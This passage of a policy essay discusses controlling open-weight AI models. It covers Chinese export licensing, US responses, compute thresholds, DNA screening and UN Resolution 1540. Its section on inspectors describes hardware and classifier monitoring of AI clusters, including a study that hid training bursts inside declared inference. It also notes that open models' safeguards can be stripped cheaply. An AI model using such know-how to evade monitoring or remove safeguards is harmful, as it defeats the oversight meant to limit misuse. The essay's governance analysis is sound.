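China might instead share its strongest weights privately with friendly governments. Its commerce ministry has already promised easier technology exports among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. This would preserve China's influence, but every recipient could leak the file. If 29 governments each held a copy and each had an independent 3% chance of a public leak per year, then:

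chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − 0.97²⁹ ≈ 59%

### Signs of change in China

According to FDD (2026), an American think tank, the limits that China's commerce ministry discussed with developers in mid-2026 would have covered both open and closed models, with simple licences for weaker models and closer control of stronger ones. Industry participants warned that tighter controls would slow innovation and make Chinese companies lose users abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

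The companies seem to have got most of what they wanted. On 16 October, the ministry proposed to ban exports of some technologies and require licences for others. According to its explanation in CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ban would cover AI that generates malicious software and keeps altering it, and AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence. But companies that open-source AI technology would get automatic licences, approved almost as soon as they applied, and anything already public would be exempt.

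The ministry didn't explain whether the ban covers general models that can write malicious software. If it does, it could apply to most strong programming models. Otherwise, it might apply only to specialised hacking tools, which aren't what governments elsewhere fear most.

Six days later, a social media account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the account assured companies they could keep selling abroad as usual. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, and People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, praised the release on 27 November.

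Public consultation on the controls closed on 15 November, and no final list seems to have appeared by early December. For now, China allows companies to publish but expects them to tell the government first. Although the licences are nearly automatic, this is a real change because officials now have a point at which they could refuse a release, and an international agreement could give them reasons to do so. Washington shares the ministry's stated fear that "non-state actors" (非国家行为体) could obtain technology for attacking critical systems.

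Some companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, already keep some of their best models closed for commercial reasons. But commercial interest doesn't reliably favour secrecy, because a company that keeps one model closed to make money may publish the next to win back customers. Moonshot's revenue from selling access to its models has reportedly tripled since it published K3, according to Sharma, and Alibaba announced in July that it would publish Qwen3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

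### Washington's reaction to Kimi K3

K3 alarmed American officials because it was cheap and nearly as good as the best American models on general tests. Sharma reports that the Trump administration raised the possibility of sanctions and considered putting Moonshot on the Entity List and making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but Axios pointed out that detailed standards for American models didn't exist yet.

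The administration had not carried out the Entity List threat by mid-October, according to CTB with Zhou Zhou. A listing might not have deterred publication, since Zhipu (Z.ai) was already on the list when it published GLM-5.3. It may still slow a company's next model by making chips harder to buy.

In November, two House committee chairmen published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They compare the trend with the spread of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace. They argue that an AI model could be harder to remove because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without saying where it came from. One of the companies they examined, DoorDash, had signed the industry letter in July.

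The chairmen's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, requiring lists of the AI components in a product, and starting an American open-weight initiative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen also want American developers of open-weight models to have access to federal computing resources, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*.

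According to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, the administration is considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. This would discourage the models' use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was the newest American position in late November, and it does not cover what American companies may publish.

### Banning foreign models is different from preventing release

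Most of these American measures restrict who may use a Chinese model in the United States. They might protect American companies' sales, keep hidden flaws out of government systems and reduce dependence on a rival. But they do little to stop a dangerous capability from spreading, because anyone can still download the model's weights, including attackers who ignore the restrictions.

| Measure | Status | Effect on the spread of dangerous weights |
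|---|---|---|
| Remove Chinese models from government systems | Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models in December 2025; the chairmen want a wider ban | Almost none |
| Make companies disclose their use of Chinese models | Under consideration | Almost none |
| Make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models | Reportedly considered in summer 2026 | Small, because foreign hosts and private copies remain |
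| Impose sanctions or trade restrictions on developers that publish | Threatened after K3 | Might deter a future release, but can't undo a past one |
| Support American open-weight models | Policy since July 2025 | Likely to increase it as the models improve |
| Require a Chinese licence for open release | Proposed, with automatic approval | None yet, but officials could start refusing |

Sharma notes that every restriction Congress has passed works through the government's own purchasing, and doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. Purchasing rules are easier to defend in court, but they do the least to limit misuse.

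American support for open weights could even make the release route faster. Suppose Chinese companies would publish a model with some dangerous capability at a rate of 0.6 a year, and a subsidised American industry would do so at 0.3:

expected wait with Chinese companies alone = 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7 years

expected wait with both = 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) ≈ 1.1 years

The rates are invented, and the effect would be small if American open-weight models stayed well behind Chinese ones, but the chairmen want the American models to catch up. They also warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing, and the same is probably true of American open-weight models. An American initiative would reduce dependence on China without adding much danger if it published only models below a capability threshold.

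### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead China to stop releases, because the government already monitors domestic internet use closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more plausible reason. An attack on another country may not be enough to stop releases. According to the House report, someone used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Beijing still proposed automatic licences for open releases about two weeks later.

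American policy also gives China reasons to keep publishing. Chip controls slow the training of dangerous models in China, but they also leave Chinese companies without enough chips to serve every foreign user, which encourages those companies to publish the models they do train. Each sudden restriction on hosted services has a similar effect, because other countries see why they might want a copy of a model that nobody can switch off.

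## What can states still agree on after the weights are public?

Once anyone can download a dangerous model, states can still agree to supervise the computers that run it, screen orders for materials an attacker needs, prosecute misuse and prepare their defences. Supervision achieves more with larger models, because few people can run one as large as Kimi K3 without renting chips. A model that fits on a single chip is easy to run unnoticed.

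The table lists what each measure would require, and how much one state outside the agreement could undo.

| Measure | What a state must do | States needed | What one outsider can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervise large clusters and cloud companies | Register clusters and make companies check their customers | The 30 or so that rent out AI chips, plus any with large private clusters | It can rent chips to anyone, up to the number it has |
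| Remove files from hosting sites | Order sites on its territory to take the model down | Those where the main sites are based | Nearly everything, because one copy online is enough |
| Screen DNA orders | Make suppliers check sequences and customers | Every state with a supplier | A great deal, because attackers can choose their supplier |
| Prosecute misuse | Pass laws and enforce them | Nearly all | It can shelter attackers who live there |
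| Strengthen defences | Fix software, stockpile equipment, watch for outbreaks | Each state that wants protection | Little, though an outbreak that starts there can spread |

Removing the file from hosting sites is the cheapest but weakest measure. It is mainly useful against altered versions. If sites declined to host models that someone had already altered to stop refusing requests, a would-be attacker would have to make that change themselves or find a less convenient source.

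### What inspectors could see

Cloud companies are a good place to start because there are so few of them. Gomes cites a count of the regions where public clouds offer AI chips, with 49 in the United States and China and 52 in the rest of the world. Those two governments alone could supervise about half of the regions. But *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI control and finds only two that would make computing providers check who their customers are.

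Checking a customer's identity doesn't reveal what the customer does with the chips. Hardware-level verification is meant to show this by measuring the chips or the cables attached to them, so that inspectors don't have to trust the operator's account. For example, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) records the electric current that an Nvidia H200 chip draws while it trains models, runs them and does unrelated work. In some recordings, the researchers hid bursts of training inside work declared as inference, as a state might do to cheat on a training limit.

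*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another method, which is to fingerprint all data entering or leaving the data centre. A fingerprint is a short code that would change if anyone altered the data, so an operator could not later show inspectors a false record. The method does not determine whether the recorded work was allowed.

A third approach is to build the controls into the chip, which could count its own operations, prove what it has run, or shut down on command. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the mechanisms that treaty verification needs most are still at the research stage. Gomes proposes limiting what chips can do unless they prove what they have run, but acknowledges that many older chips can't provide that proof.

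Inspectors could use these tools to determine whether a cluster is running a model or training one. That would help enforce a limit on training, but it would help much less against misuse. A model uses about the same amount of computation to explain a vaccine as to explain a weapon, so the current drawn and the number of operations look alike in both cases.

Telling them apart requires inspecting the model's inputs and outputs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests running classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, on every prompt, output and use of a software tool. The classifiers are meant to catch forbidden AI research, but the same method could be used to look for attacks. The paper warns that this gives high confidence only if inspectors cover virtually all the relevant clusters, because inference needs few chips.

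Reading everything also has serious drawbacks. A company would have to let inspectors' software examine its secrets, and a government could use the same software to find dissidents. Classifiers also make mistakes, as Hugging Face discovered when closed models refused to analyse the attack on its systems. Confidential computing hides customers' data from the cloud company, which then can't check for misuse unless the classifier runs inside the protected part of the chip.

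### Applying the 16-chip limit

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would put every cluster larger than 16 H100s under supervision. Koopmanschap and Barten list two proposals with higher limits. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, would start licensing hardware at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would start at 10¹⁸. An H100 performs about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so these limits equal roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. The table shows how many copies of K3, a very large open-weight model, and gpt-oss-120b, a small one, would fit below each limit, assuming a copy of K3 needs 25 H100s and a copy of gpt-oss-120b needs one.

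| Proposal | Largest unsupervised cluster | Copies of Kimi K3 | Copies of gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | 0 | 16 |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 H100s | 4 | 100 |
| Aguirre | About 1,000 H100s | 40 | 1,000 |

Only the strictest limit catches K3, and even that depends on the type of chip. Scher and colleagues count speed and ignore memory, which is reasonable for a limit on training. But Nvidia's H200 calculates about as fast as an H100 and has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80:

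memory of 16 H200s = 16 × 141 gigabytes ≈ 2.26 terabytes

That is enough for K3, and the cluster would still be within the limit. An agreement meant to control the running of models would also need to limit memory.

K3 can also run, slowly, on a large server with no AI chips at all. Its active parameters take up 52 gigabytes at 4 bits each, and the server has to read that much for every token. A recent server can read about 460 gigabytes per second from ordinary memory:

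speed = 460 ÷ 52 ≈ 9 tokens per second

This is a best case, and it is too slow for long hacking attempts. It is fast enough for somebody with questions about biology.

A limit low enough to cover gpt-oss-120b would have to be below a single H100, so it would also cover powerful home computers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer hardware out of their analysis. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor it and think it would be wrong to try. Gomes points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio already run compressed models on home computers, and cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Increasingly capable models will therefore become cheap to run below any limit that governments could acceptably enforce.

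Inspectors would also have to find undeclared clusters. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an image classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket. An entire site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and could run four copies of K3.

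Sales records help to trace chips, but not all of them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. If those were all H100s, they could hold 40,000 copies of K3. A cluster limit is therefore worth having as a way to restrain large-scale use, such as thousands of copies searching for software flaws at once, but it can't stop a small group that needs only one copy.

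### Controlling what an attack needs

Someone who wants to make a virus may order synthetic DNA from a company. Under a screening rule, the company compares each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and checks who is buying. Screening works whether the attacker used a downloaded model, a hosted one or a textbook.

The weakness of screening DNA orders is that attackers can choose where to order. Even if companies that handle 99% of the world's orders screen them properly, an attacker who knows which companies handle the rest can send every order to them. Member states could refuse to import DNA from companies that don't screen, and could stop selling them the machines and chemicals they need. Because parcels of DNA are small, restricting those sales is probably more reliable than searching the post.

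*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nuclear non-proliferation has been enormously costly but somewhat enforceable, because weapons depend on enriched uranium. DNA suppliers are a weaker bottleneck than enrichment plants because they serve ordinary laboratories worldwide. Hacking has no comparable bottleneck, since an attacker needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

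### Resolution 1540 as a pattern

Criminal law has to reach nearly everywhere, because attackers can work from any country. Getting 190 governments to negotiate and ratify a treaty could take many years. The UN Security Council took a quicker route for weapons of mass destruction in April 2004, when it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540. The resolution requires every state to have domestic controls that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups.

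The text begins by declaring the spread of these weapons a threat to international peace and security (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). Under the UN Charter, this finding lets the Council impose duties on all 193 member states, including those that would never have signed a treaty. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could therefore bind every member state if the other three permanent members did not veto it and enough elected members voted for it.

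Resolution 1540 already provides part of the legal basis for dealing with AI. It requires states to forbid groups from making biological weapons, whatever tools they use, and that includes downloaded models. States could build on this by treating DNA screening as one of the controls the resolution requires. The resolution doesn't cover hacking unless the target is one of these weapons or the materials for them, so states would need a separate resolution or treaty for attacks on hospitals or power grids.

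States have been far better at reporting on their controls under the resolution than at the harder work of putting them in place. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing from an independent group that follows the Council, states that 185 countries had submitted a first report on their controls by March 2026, and that 157 had named an official contact. But according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, only six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have passed export-control laws. At a meeting in March, Council members said that many developing countries struggle to get technical help.

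Oversight is also weak. In mid-March 2026, the committee that oversees the resolution had no chair and only six of its nine experts. The United States wants the experts to have more freedom, while Russia wants the committee to direct them closely. The United States complained that one member's objections had kept the experts from attending regional meetings. In a November 2025 briefing, the previous chair credited states with significant progress, according to a United Nations text, but the resolution had by then been in force for 21 years.

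Some states have already raised AI in this setting. Slovenia told the Council that rapid advances in AI make it more likely that such weapons will reach non-state actors, and asked governments to consider this in their laws and reports. The committee must complete a full review by December 2027. The UK government's *Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today* calls the review an opportunity to strengthen the resolution. The committee has just published its first voluntary guide, on export controls. A second guide, on DNA screening and AI, would be a modest next step and would not need a new treaty.

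Export controls on the models themselves would add little after release. *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, suggests ways to make such controls more effective but notes that the main algorithms are usually open source.

### What UN bodies have said about open models

UN forums have discussed the spread of AI to non-state groups for several years. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), gives two examples, neither of them binding. Government experts adopted principles on autonomous weapons in 2019 that mention the danger of terrorists acquiring such weapons, and a General Assembly resolution of December 2024 raises the spread of AI to non-state actors. UNIDIR thinks the debate has been too narrow, because people often assume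 that the danger is an autonomous weapon falling into the wrong hands. Controls designed for that case rely on detecting a shipment or a buyer, and a downloaded model may have neither.

UNIDIR therefore began a project with a case study on how malicious groups could use open-source language models. The next phase was to examine whether existing arms-control agreements, export controls and information-sharing arrangements could be adapted to AI, and where national law enforcement falls short. UNIDIR promised concrete recommendations for governments, international bodies and industry. In November 2026, *Open-source AI and its implications for international security* (Lopez Conte, 2026) examined why policy has not kept pace with the spread of these models to malicious groups. The UN discussion is still far from producing an agreed rule on model weights.

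### Adapting before a capability spreads

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should put most of their effort into defence. Toner accepts that AI could help terrorists hack a power grid or engineer smallpox, but disagrees with people who want to keep such capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely.

A policy aimed at the frontier can concentrate on the few developers with the largest computers, however fast the technology moves. But a policy aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, has to cover more people every year, because reproducing that capability keeps getting cheaper. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land,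 since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner would instead use the preparation window, which the essay calls an "adaptation buffer", to strengthen defences. Governments could prepare for hacking by training the operators of critical infrastructure, building the best closed models into defensive software and planning how to recover from a major attack. For biological threats, Toner suggests DNA screening, stockpiles of protective equipment, better disease monitoring, and vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. Toner also supports limited delays to open release and better forecasts of coming capabilities, because both give defenders more time.

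Scher and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that some attacks, perhaps including those with biological weapons, will be cheap to carry out and infeasible to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a while. For example, AI could learn to attack critical software before society has finished securing it. They also expect superintelligence to create new kinds of weapon, and think at least one would probably be catastrophic and too difficult to stop.

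Toner concedes much of this. The essay says adaptation might fail if progress is very fast, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. It also excludes loss of control, because people have little experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether defenders can finish in time. Several months is enough for some software repairs but not for a new vaccine.

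That weakens the case for waiting until a particular biological danger appears, but not the case for defences that work against many dangers. A government can buy masks, improve ventilation and require DNA screening without knowing which virus somebody will make. Toner thought developers' own tests already gave enough warning to start preparing for known pathogens.

The objection from Scher and colleagues also loses some practical force once the weights are public. It remains a good reason to prevent the next dangerous release, or to stop training before a superintelligence exists. But for a model people have already downloaded, the alternative to adapting is monitoring inference almost everywhere, which Scher and colleagues call more invasive than their own plan.

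### Light duties for everyone, or heavy duties for a few?

States could seek an agreement like Resolution 1540, with modest duties for nearly everyone, or a stricter one among the states with the most chips. Because reductions in misuse add up across countries, a rough comparison is possible:

reduction = share of misuse in the states covered × share of duties they carry out × cut where they do

Suppose light duties would cut misuse by 40% wherever states carried them out, and that states carried out about 55% of them, as with export controls in Southeast Asia. A universal agreement would then cut misuse by 22%. Now suppose a few states account for half the world's misuse, and that they would carry out 95% of much heavier duties, which cut misuse by 80% where carried out. An agreement among them alone would cut the world's misuse by 38%, less any misuse that moved abroad. If the other states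 accepted the light duties, the cut would grow by another 11 points, and misuse would have fewer places to move to.

Better execution may be worth as much as stricter rules. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the universal agreement would achieve 36%, nearly as much as the strict one, if states carried out 90% of the light duties instead of 55%. Improving execution would require money and trained staff more than new commitments, and many governments would accept help with screening software or laboratory inspections more readily than foreign inspectors in their data centres.

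The right mix also depends on the danger. For hacking, heavy duties on the states with large cloud providers make sense, because attackers need chips to run many copies. For a pandemic, one neglected DNA supplier could be enough to enable an attack, so broad participation matters more, and every state should have a duty to screen DNA orders. Neither danger justifies searching homes and small offices for computers that can run a model. Governments that did this would lose the cooperation they need for everything else and still miss most copies.
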